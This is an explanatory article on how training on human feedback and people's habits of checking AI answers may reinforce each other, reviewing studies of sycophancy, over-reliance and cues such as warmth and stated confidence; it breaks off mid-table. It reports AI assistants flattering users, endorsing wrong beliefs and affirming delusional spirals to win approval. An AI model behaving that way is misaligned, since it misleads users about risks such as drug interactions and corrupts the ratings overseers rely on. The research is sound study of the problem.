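# How training on human feedback and people's habits of checking AI answers affect each other

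## What is the loop between training and checking?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers build them in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns language and a great deal of knowledge from an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers turn it into something that answers questions. Much of this work relies on human judgment. People say which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like those.

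Training on human feedback works only as well as people can tell good answers from bad ones. For many questions, that requires checking, which means any effort to test an answer before accepting it, such as looking up a source, running code or redoing a step of a calculation. Checking takes time, and people can skip it. They may then approve an unchecked answer because it sounds right or agrees with what they already believed. Training on that approval may produce more answers with the same qualities, which may give people less reason to check. This would be a feedback loop, in which people's judgments and the model shape each other. Whether the full loop occurs anywhere is still an open question.

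### How human judgment enters training

The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF and its close relatives are forms of preference-based training, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate more highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), divides the usual method into three steps.

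Developers first train the model on sample questions with good answers, because a model fresh from pretraining only continues text. In Lambert's example, a pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then adds text about the governor of Florida and the calendar for 2009.

Next, a rater, someone a company pays or recruits to judge answers for training, reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, often on a scale with several grades of preference. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a win or loss. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The wider the gap between two answers' scores, the higher the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one.

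In the last step, the assistant writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process pushes towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a developer can apply similar pressure without retraining, by generating several answers and showing the user only the one that scores best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the pairs, though the human choices matter just as much. The best known of these is Direct Preference Optimization.

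Each of those choices carries little information. Lambert notes that the winning answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. He also gives the standard defence of the approach, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That seems right for a short poem, but much less obviously so for a question about drug interactions, where judging the answer takes the same knowledge as writing it unless the rater looks it up.

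In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without human raters by rewarding answers that match a known result or pass a test. Lambert lists this as the newest part of post-training, alongside training on sample answers and preferences. The loop therefore mainly concerns answers that no automatic test can check, such as advice, explanations, summaries and feedback on someone's work.

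Human judgment also reaches the model through user feedback, meaning the signals people give while using a product, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or continued use. To these signals, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, add the mood of the user's next message and whether the person comes back the following day. Working at Meta, they trained a reward model to predict how likely users of the company's chatbot were to put a heart on an answer. They argue that hired annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of everyday users. This is a fair argument about taste but a weaker one about accuracy, since a heart on an answer that pleased someone doesn't show whether that person checked it. Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

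Companies also use live tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, describes giving a small number of users a candidate version and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Even if no ratings from such a test enter the training data, releasing the version that people liked better selects for approval.

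AI models can also act as judges. In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles, and a model applies them when it criticises answers or chooses between them. A rubric works similarly but sets criteria for one task. The publisher Manning, in its outline of a chapter on these methods, describes mixed arrangements that send hard or sensitive cases to humans and leave most of the work to AI. Human judgment still enters through the wording of the criteria, which can be flawed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, warn that a judge instructed to value supportiveness or empathy may reward validation where the user needed correcting.

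Developers seldom train models on user approval alone. OpenAI says its reward signals reflect several considerations, including whether users like the answers and whether the answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written guidelines. The effect of approval from users who haven't checked the answers depends partly on how much weight a developer gives it.

### Sycophancy, trust and reliance

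Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the case calls for correction or qualification. Agreeing with a user who is right is warranted, and an assistant that withheld such agreement would be worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues base their measurements on this distinction. They establish how sound the user's claim is, then classify the response to it. They count omission as a form of endorsement, so an answer that never explicitly agrees can still be sycophantic if it leaves out a warning the user needed.

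Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira and colleagues consider only false beliefs that the user states or implies. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes answers with no factual error if affirming the user has displaced independent judgment, but it doesn't count warmth or politeness alone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for flattery. The narrow definitions are easier to measure because the true answer is known, but they miss cases such as a user who wants praise for a hopeless business plan. The distinction between flattery and ignorance matters less for the loop than in the laboratory, because an answer that agrees with a false belief looks the same to a reader who doesn't check it, whichever of the two produced it.

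A second group of terms describes the person. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting an AI answer or acting on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on this difference and notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists some other motives for reliance, including saving time and reducing workload. Surveys of how much people trust an assistant are therefore a poor guide to what they do with its answers.

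Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. To avoid both, a person has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones and be willing to act on the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing over a task one should have kept as over-reliance, and they use "dependence" only for a longer-term pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own judgment and learning.

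Deference, by contrast, means putting the AI's judgment in place of one's own, whether or not the AI is right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two policies. Under the first, which he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a reliable system replaces the user's own reasons. Under the second, the output counts as one weighty reason among others. Lange calls both policies deference, but here the word means only replacement. The argument for replacement is that if a system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own reasons can only make you less accurate. Lange replies that even a very accurate system may have missed something the user knows, and that it gives few outward signs when it fails. Someone who defers to a correct answer has not over-relied, while someone who weighs the evidence carefully and still accepts a wrong answer has over-relied without deferring.

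The checking rate is the share of answers that a person or group checks. The false approval rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that evaluators judge correct. The checking rate can rise without the false approval rate falling, because a check can miss an error.

### The four links

The loop consists of four claims about cause and effect:

1. How much people check affects the ratings they give.
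2. Those ratings shape the reward.
3. Training on the reward shapes the assistant's answers.
4. The answers affect how much people check.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore back. He wrongly believes that the painkiller ibuprofen is safe to take with it, and he asks an assistant how much he can take. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The assistant could confirm his belief and give a dose, or it could tell him not to combine them without asking a doctor or pharmacist.

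Earlier, during training, a rater compared two such answers to a question much like his. If she looked up the interaction, she chose the correction. If she did not, she had to judge by other things, such as which answer sounded surer or came closer to giving the man what he had asked for. The confirming answer may do well on that basis, but a warning can also sound careful and expert, and then hasty ratings would favour the correct answer. It is almost obvious that checking changes ratings, but only data can show which way they change on average over many questions.

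One rater's choice has almost no effect on the reward model, but over thousands of comparisons the model learns to favour whatever the winning answers have in common, including agreement with the user if agreeing answers won too often. The reward gap measures this as the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers when the user is wrong. If the gap is above zero, the reward favours telling mistaken users that they are right, and training on it can be expected to make the next version of the assistant do so more often. The size of the change depends on the optimisation pressure and on how often the assistant already gave each kind of answer.

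The man now reads the assistant's answer. If it confirms what he believed, he has no disagreement to resolve and leaves the leaflet in the box, but if it corrects him, he may check the leaflet or ask at the pharmacy, even if only to prove the assistant wrong. When he gives the confirming answer a thumbs-up and the developer trains on such ratings, his approval of an answer he didn't check helps shape the answers that users rate next.

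Checking fewer answers can be sensible when answers really do become more accurate. The danger is that checking falls faster than errors do, or that answers grow more convincing without growing more correct. The same links could also work in people's favour if careful raters marked down false reassurance, which would close the reward gap and lead later versions of the assistant to correct the man.

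### Where the loop could run

Training and checking form a loop only if the people whose checking habits change also supply the judgments used in training, or influence the people who do. The man with the sore back and the rater who compared answers to his question are different people, and she doesn't check less carefully just because he does.

The loop could run among paid raters. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect comparisons of answers from their current family of models, and that a typical contract might bring in weekly batches for six weeks. Raters may therefore see answers from models that earlier ratings shaped, and if those answers have become more polished, the raters may look things up less often. But raters follow instructions, and an employer can pay for time to check. Raters also often don't hold the belief that a sycophantic answer would flatter. Someone rating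 an answer about ibuprofen for a sore back, for example, may not have a sore back and perhaps has no opinion about ibuprofen. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Using different people might avoid sycophancy, but it makes long conversations impractical to collect.

Among a product's users, the same person asks the question, reads the answer and rates it, with their own beliefs at stake and no guidelines to follow. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that if people prefer and trust assistants that agree with them, developers may have an incentive to supply sycophancy despite its risks. That commercial incentive would operate through live tests and usage figures even at a company that never trained on thumbs-up ratings.

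A shorter loop could form within minutes in one long conversation, without ratings or retraining. After the assistant says the two drugs are fine together, the man writes that he will take ibuprofen every day, and the assistant replies from a transcript in which it has already agreed with him. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that reliance can build up over many turns, and that an agreeable model may reinforce users' beliefs and discourage them from questioning those beliefs. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that repeated praise may inflate trust, though it also predicts that mechanical or exaggerated praise will put people off, which would limit the effect. The worst outcomes on record are the delusional spirals described in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), in which users voiced fear or doubt about what was happening to them and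 the assistant kept affirming their interpretation. Only the effect of answers on checking carries over from the larger loop, and the growing transcript takes the place of ratings and rewards.

Researchers have mostly studied the links one at a time. Those who study reliance tend to treat the assistant as fixed and observe the person, while those who study training treat the ratings as fixed and observe the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that even studies of training are hard to compare, because they trace sycophancy to different parts of the process and use different definitions, test settings and judges. A strong finding about crowdworkers choosing between two short answers is only weak evidence about a patient on the fortieth turn of a conversation.

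## How often do people accept wrong AI answers?

The loop depends on people approving answers they haven't checked. Researchers have studied this behavior through surveys, records of real conversations, and experiments in which the assistant is set up to give wrong answers, and their results differ widely. In one experiment, people who consulted an assistant followed about 80% of its wrong answers. One company found a visible fact-check in about 9% of its users' conversations. Neither figure measures how often people check answers, which few researchers have tried to measure directly.

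Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research on how people deal with hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models can produce. They separate doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. They mark all 18 studies in their table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining doubt. Most researchers change something about the answer, see whether people's decisions change, and infer what happened in between. They then can't tell whether someone who accepted a wrong answer never checked it or checked it and missed the error. Extra time might help a person who never checked, but a person who missed the error needs more knowledge or a better source.

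Blanchard and colleagues were most interested in chatbots that organisations offer to their customers, patients and staff, but found very few studies of these in real settings. Most of the evidence below comes from questionnaires, puzzles and invented cases.

### What people say they do

The best-known survey figure comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), in which 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the university's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Employees were asked how often they had done this, and the 66% includes everyone who didn't answer "never". About 24% answered "rarely", and 42% answered "sometimes" or more often. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe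 (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite the figure as the share of employees who rely on a model's output without verifying it, which makes it sound as if they all do so regularly.

The same survey included questions about good habits, such as verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it. Averaged over several such questions, about half of employees said they did these things most of the time or always, and around 5% said never. By their own account, most people who use AI at work check some answers and use others unchecked. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI output. The two results probably differ partly because of who answered and how the questions were worded.

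These figures don't measure how often people accept wrong answers, because an unchecked answer may be correct. The survey's closest measure of over-reliance is the 56% of employees who said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. That figure includes people who misread a correct answer and leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers suspect that careless use is more common than respondents reported, since people like to appear responsible even in an anonymous survey.

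Ryser and colleagues' own study gives an idea of how many AI mistakes can go unnoticed. They recruited 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, through their university, LinkedIn and email, and asked them mostly open-ended questions. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination and 14% weren't sure. The questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and a few participants who hadn't known about hallucinations seem to have lost trust while filling it in. One began to worry about all the texts ChatGPT had summarised for them, but could have honestly reported no AI mistakes in a survey before then.

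### What shows up in real conversations

Studies of conversation logs don't rely on people's memory. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used one of the company's own models to classify 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. The sample contained only substantial conversations with several exchanges. For each one, the classifier recorded whether the user showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with using AI well.

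Users checked facts or claims that mattered in 8.7% of conversations. They questioned reasoning that didn't hold up in 15.8%, noticed that the assistant might lack some context in 20.3%, and refined or built on an earlier answer in 85.7%. People evidently often work on the answers but seldom check in the chat whether they are true. They checked facts even less often when the assistant had produced something like a document or code, in 5.5% of those conversations compared with 9.2% of the rest.

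The 8.7% figure is the share of conversations in which a check appears in the transcript, not the rate at which people check answers. It is too low in one respect, since Anthropic points out that users may run the code, test the app somewhere else or compare a claim with what they already know without this appearing in the transcript. Counting by conversation also inflates the figure, because one check among thirty answers counts the same as thirty checks. Some conversations, such as those asking for help with a birthday poem, must also have contained little to check. Nobody established which of the assistant's answers were wrong, so the logs can't be used to work out how often people accepted wrong ones.

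Anthropic also thinks its users that week were probably early adopters, already comfortable with AI. The index excludes brief exchanges. People may check answers least when they ask one quick question and leave, or they may ask quick questions mainly when little depends on the answer.

### What people do when the answer is wrong

In experiments, unlike in surveys and logs, researchers can know which AI answers are wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

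In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, while the other 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. Participants typed in their own final answers.

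People who could use the AI assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer as their own 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could use the assistant solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those on which it was set to answer incorrectly.

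The 80% figure overstates the harm the assistant did. The planted error was the wrong answer people tend to give to puzzles like these, and people working alone got more than half of them wrong, so many of the participants who "followed" the assistant would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better estimate of the harm, although it includes puzzles that participants answered without opening the chat. If the assistant affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by roughly 27 points, which is still a large effect given that they were free to overrule it.

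The second experiment used both online and laboratory participants, and the third used only online participants. In both, everyone could use the assistant on all but one puzzle, which served as the comparison. In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant.

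| Experiment and condition | People | Rejected a correct answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistant available | 238 | 7.3% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 257 | 19.7% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 228 | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 212 | 12.4% | 80.0% |
| 3: payment and feedback | 238 | 7.8% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave call accepting an AI's answer without critical evaluation "cognitive surrender". In their pooled data, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed its wrong answer in 73.2% of cases, overruled it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave count every case in the first group as surrender. But they grouped cases by what people answered, so the first group would include participants who thought hard about the AI's explanation and found it convincing, as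 well as those who just copied its answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how experts handle wrong AI advice in their own subject. In this randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice was error-free for one group, while for the other the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of it. All the physicians had already taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included strategies for evaluating a model's output, according to the trial's registration by Akhtar (2025), *Trust or Verify?*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that around 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

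According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The newsletter describes this as a 14-point reduction, but the difference between the two scores is 11.6 points, so the larger figure may include a statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Part of the gap could reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Because the trial had no group that worked without AI, it cannot show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

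People have few ways to look anything up when the task is a puzzle or an invented case, so such tasks reveal little about how checking fails in practice. A study by Liu and colleagues, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, comes closer to everyday use. The researchers recorded the screens and actions of 77 people who used a language model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, and added plausible misinformation to its answers. The people who accepted most of it tended to skip the reading at the start, copy whole paragraphs and go back to the model repeatedly. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. People who accepted little of it read the task carefully and moved through the material in smaller steps. This doesn't prove that careful reading protected them, since more able people may read more carefully, but it shows that researchers can observe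 how people check answers by recording them as they work.

### When people reject correct answers

People also reject correct AI answers. When Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the assistant and it was right, they overruled it 7% to 33% of the time, depending on the conditions. The highest rate was in the group with 30 seconds per puzzle, who followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Some of that may be people who ran out of time, because the researchers scored late answers as incorrect. The difference from the group without a time limit was also not statistically reliable.

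These rates don't count the times people never asked the assistant, which is another form of under-reliance. In the first experiment, participants left the chat closed on almost half of the puzzles where it would have given them the correct answer. In the second, 170 of the 485 participants used it at most once. Of these 170, those with unlimited time solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Frequent users with unlimited time solved 80.0% when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%.

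When the assistant was wrong about half the time, heavy users and abstainers did equally well. If it had been wrong only 5% of the time and everyone had behaved the same way, heavy users would have solved about 77% of the problems, and abstainers would have scored about 25 percentage points lower. An experiment that plants errors in half of all answers is useful for observing over-reliance, but it is a rather poor test of whether reliance is a mistake in general.

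People can end up with the wrong answer even when the model they are using is able to produce the right one. Blanchard and colleagues summarise a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what was wrong in ten clinical scenarios and what the patient should do. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some people may have rejected good advice, but others may have left out a symptom, or the model may have given them several possibilities without making clear which was most likely.

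Older research found the same reluctance with simpler systems. Shaw and Nave cite studies in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make an error, and others in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's on structured tasks. People have no general tendency to accept or refuse an algorithm's answers that holds for every task.

### What predicts each error

Trust is the most consistent predictor of over-reliance. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. They also opened the chat more often. In the second experiment, people with more trust were more likely to follow the assistant whether or not it was right. More trust therefore seems largely to replace one kind of error with another, because trusting people miss fewer correct answers but accept more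 wrong ones.

In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers after consulting the assistant. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) also did better when the assistant was wrong, but apparently mainly because they consulted it less. Doing so avoids good advice along with bad, so it is different from being able to tell the two apart. The second experiment didn't confirm that either trait predicts following the assistant, though both were associated with resisting wrong answers in the pooled data.

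Paying people and giving them feedback made them overrule the assistant more than twice as often when it was wrong and slightly less often when it was right. Because they received both together, it is unclear which one caused the improvement.

University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers surveyed employees whose organisations use AI and found that, with other factors held constant, those who trusted AI more at work reported less critical engagement with its output, while those with more AI literacy reported more. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from Lee and colleagues' survey of knowledge workers, in which confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking and confidence in one's own ability at the task was associated with more.

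Literacy protects people less reliably than this suggests. Employees with AI training also reported more careless and inappropriate use, even after the researchers controlled for how often they used AI. The literacy measure relied partly on how people rated their own skill, and those who rate their skill highly may also rate their diligence highly. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice.

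### When is it sensible not to check?

Nobody checks everything, and nobody should. Checking has a cost, and it pays only when the expected saving is larger. In symbols, a person should check an answer if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check would catch the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *k* is the cost of checking.

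Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting a wrong answer wastes 60 minutes, and that a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes per answer. That is less than the five minutes the check takes, so the person does better to accept answers without checking. If 20% of answers are wrong, checking saves 9.6 minutes per answer and is worth doing. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 10%.

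The other terms can matter just as much. The man taking warfarin could suffer serious bleeding and needs perhaps two minutes to read a leaflet, so he should read it even if the assistant is nearly always right about drugs. Someone who knows very little about a subject might catch only 30% of errors with the five-minute check. At the 20% error rate, checking would save this person 3.6 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. People who can't judge an answer therefore have less reason to try, although they are also the most exposed to its mistakes. They would do better to find another kind of check, such as asking a pharmacist.

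The rule also ignores the possibility that a check will lead someone to reject a correct answer. A fuller version would subtract the expected loss from such mistakes. That loss is small when people check against a reliable source, but it could cancel the benefit of checking for someone who trusts a half-remembered fact over a correct answer.

Some people already reason in roughly this way. About 11% of the users in Ryser and colleagues' study described adjusting their trust to the importance of the question. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Shaw and Nave likewise accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. Their unpaid participants lost nothing by getting a puzzle wrong, so under this rule they had no material reason to check. Payment gave participants something to lose, and feedback showed them how often the assistant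 was wrong. They then overruled it more often, as the rule would predict, but still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers.

To apply the rule, people have to know roughly how often the assistant is wrong, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In the first experiment, participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Participants who got more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. Without feedback, people can't tell the errors they accept from correct answers.

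The rule is also about the person's own losses. People bear the consequences of acting on an answer, but usually not of giving it a thumbs-up. If a developer trains on a mistaken rating, the harm falls on later users. A user can therefore be quite right not to spend five minutes checking an answer before rating it.

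## What in an answer makes people check less?

People seldom know how likely an answer is to be wrong, so they have to decide whether to check it based on how sure it sounds, how long it is, what reasons it gives, how friendly it is and whether it agrees with them. If training strengthens one of these features and that feature makes people check less, the checking rate may fall even though the answers are no more accurate.

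Many experiments on these features measure how much people say they trust an answer or the assistant, and others record whether people accept the answer. Few record whether people look anything up, although the loop between training and checking depends on that.

### How much does checking depend on the answer?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, logged how people checked answers instead of asking them about it afterwards. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Beside each question, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed an answer with links to sources. About half of these answers were right. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded which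 pages they opened.

Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. Most of the variation in checking came from differences between people, and almost none from differences between questions. Participants were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so the false answers apparently contained no signs of error that readers could use. But participants checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

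Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people checked. By a rough conversion of the published estimates, a person one standard deviation more trusting than average was about 20 percentage points less likely to open a website for a given question. Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they asked about it after the task. The causation could run either way, because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong and people who checked may have lost trust after finding errors.

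Opening websites didn't make people more accurate. The researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in the search results as the wrong answer to each question, so a quick search could seem to confirm it. They suspect that participants settled for a single source that agreed with the chatbot. People who used other AI tools more did better overall, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The difference may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

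These people probably checked more than they would at home. Most of those who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and every question came with a search button.

### Stated confidence

The wording that introduces an answer seems to strongly affect whether people accept it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists introductory phrases with a percentage for each, which appears to be how often people relied on answers that began that way. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored 4%, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I am certain it's" 96% and "I know it's" 100%. Phrases that expressed milder doubt varied widely. "I'm fairly sure it's" scored 68%, while a phrase with "most likely" scored 84%, the same as "I am sure it's". Almost all the lowest-scoring phrases admit doubt and then add "maybe". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which would fit 25 responses per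 phrase, so small differences between phrases aren't meaningful.

People who decline to rely on an answer don't necessarily check it. Someone who reads "maybe" may just guess something else instead of looking the matter up, and then a hedge on a correct answer does harm. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues that varied how an AI expressed uncertainty when answering medical questions. Participants could also consult other sources. People with the AI looked things up less often and answered less accurately than people without it. Searching the web made them less likely to agree blindly, but didn't fully close the gap in accuracy. Yazan and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that uncertainty doesn't lead people with an AI assistant to seek more information. Kim and colleagues measured searching by asking participants whether they had used another source,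 which is weaker evidence than a log of their searches.

Confident wording may make people much more likely to accept an answer, but its effect on checking is uncertain. Hedges would help most if they appeared mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong.

### Explanations and length

An explanation should help people judge an answer by showing them the reasoning, but people can also accept it instead of checking. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true. Some saw a language model's verdict and explanation, while others saw passages found by a search engine. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people with explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Participants had been asked to check the claims, so wrong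 explanations misled people who were already trying to find the truth. The experiment can't show whether explanations make people less likely to start checking.

Explanations also fail to tell people how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants saw answers from several models with the standard explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers scored these judgments by expected calibration error:

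ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

To calculate it, they sort all *N* judgments into bands *b* by stated confidence and find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. If people were 90% confident on average in a band where 60% of the answers were correct, the gap would be 30 percentage points. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more judgments, so a score of zero means that confidence matched accuracy in every band.

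People's judgments had a much larger error than the models' own confidence scores. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' scores were also overconfident, but less so. They contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, which the models' explanations didn't convey. This study measured how much people believed the answers, not whether they checked them, but under the rule for when to check, someone who underestimates the chance of an error will check too little.

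Length is hard to separate from explanation, because a longer answer usually contains more reasons. It is also a weak sign of accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) also recorded the length of answers to factual and medical questions. Each extra 100 characters went with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. At that rate, an answer 1,000 characters longer than another would be wrong only about three percentage points less often, which is too small a difference to justify skipping a check.

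A longer answer also takes longer to check, whatever readers think of its length, because it usually makes more claims. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking. Someone with five minutes may check one claim in a ten-claim answer and accept the other nine without checking. To isolate the effect of length on belief, an experiment has to pad an answer without adding reasons. To learn about the loop between training and checking, it would also have to record what people look up.

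### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. They wrote the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rephrase them, so that both groups got the same facts and the same errors. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a cheerful offer to say more. Participants rated the warm chatbot somewhat warmer than the neutral one, at 5.66 versus 4.78 on a seven-point scale.

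In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with the warm chatbot. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if warmth had no effect.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.49 | .39 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.27 | .75 |
| Opened an ordinary website | 0.55 | .50 |
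| Agreed when the chatbot was right | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreed when the chatbot was wrong | 2.05 | .030 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | .35 |

Warmth had no detectable effect on any form of checking, though it may still have had one. By a rough conversion, the estimate for opening a website is compatible with anything from a fall of about 17 percentage points to a rise of about 8, because people differed too much for a sample of 199 to give a more precise estimate.

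People agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. The effect was almost the same size when the chatbot was right, though it just missed the usual .05 threshold. The simpler reading is that warmth may raise agreement in general, whereas Yazan and colleagues conclude that it nudges people to side with the chatbot when sources conflict. The p-value of .030 for wrong answers is modest evidence even for a general effect, given this many tests. The extra agreement with wrong answers didn't reliably lower accuracy, perhaps because each question had four options and some people who resisted the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

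Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided what to trust. Four held it against the chatbot and three said it helped. Yazan and colleagues therefore think warmth influences people without their noticing. That is possible, but few people would mention manner if it hardly mattered to them, too.

### Agreement with the reader

The largest experiments on agreement are in Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in its final form in *Science* in March 2026. They first found that, across 11 models, AI answers endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster had. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

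Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such agreement. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from that forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. The table gives the average advantage of the agreeing reply, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

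| Experiment | People | Quality | Trust in ability | Willingness to return |
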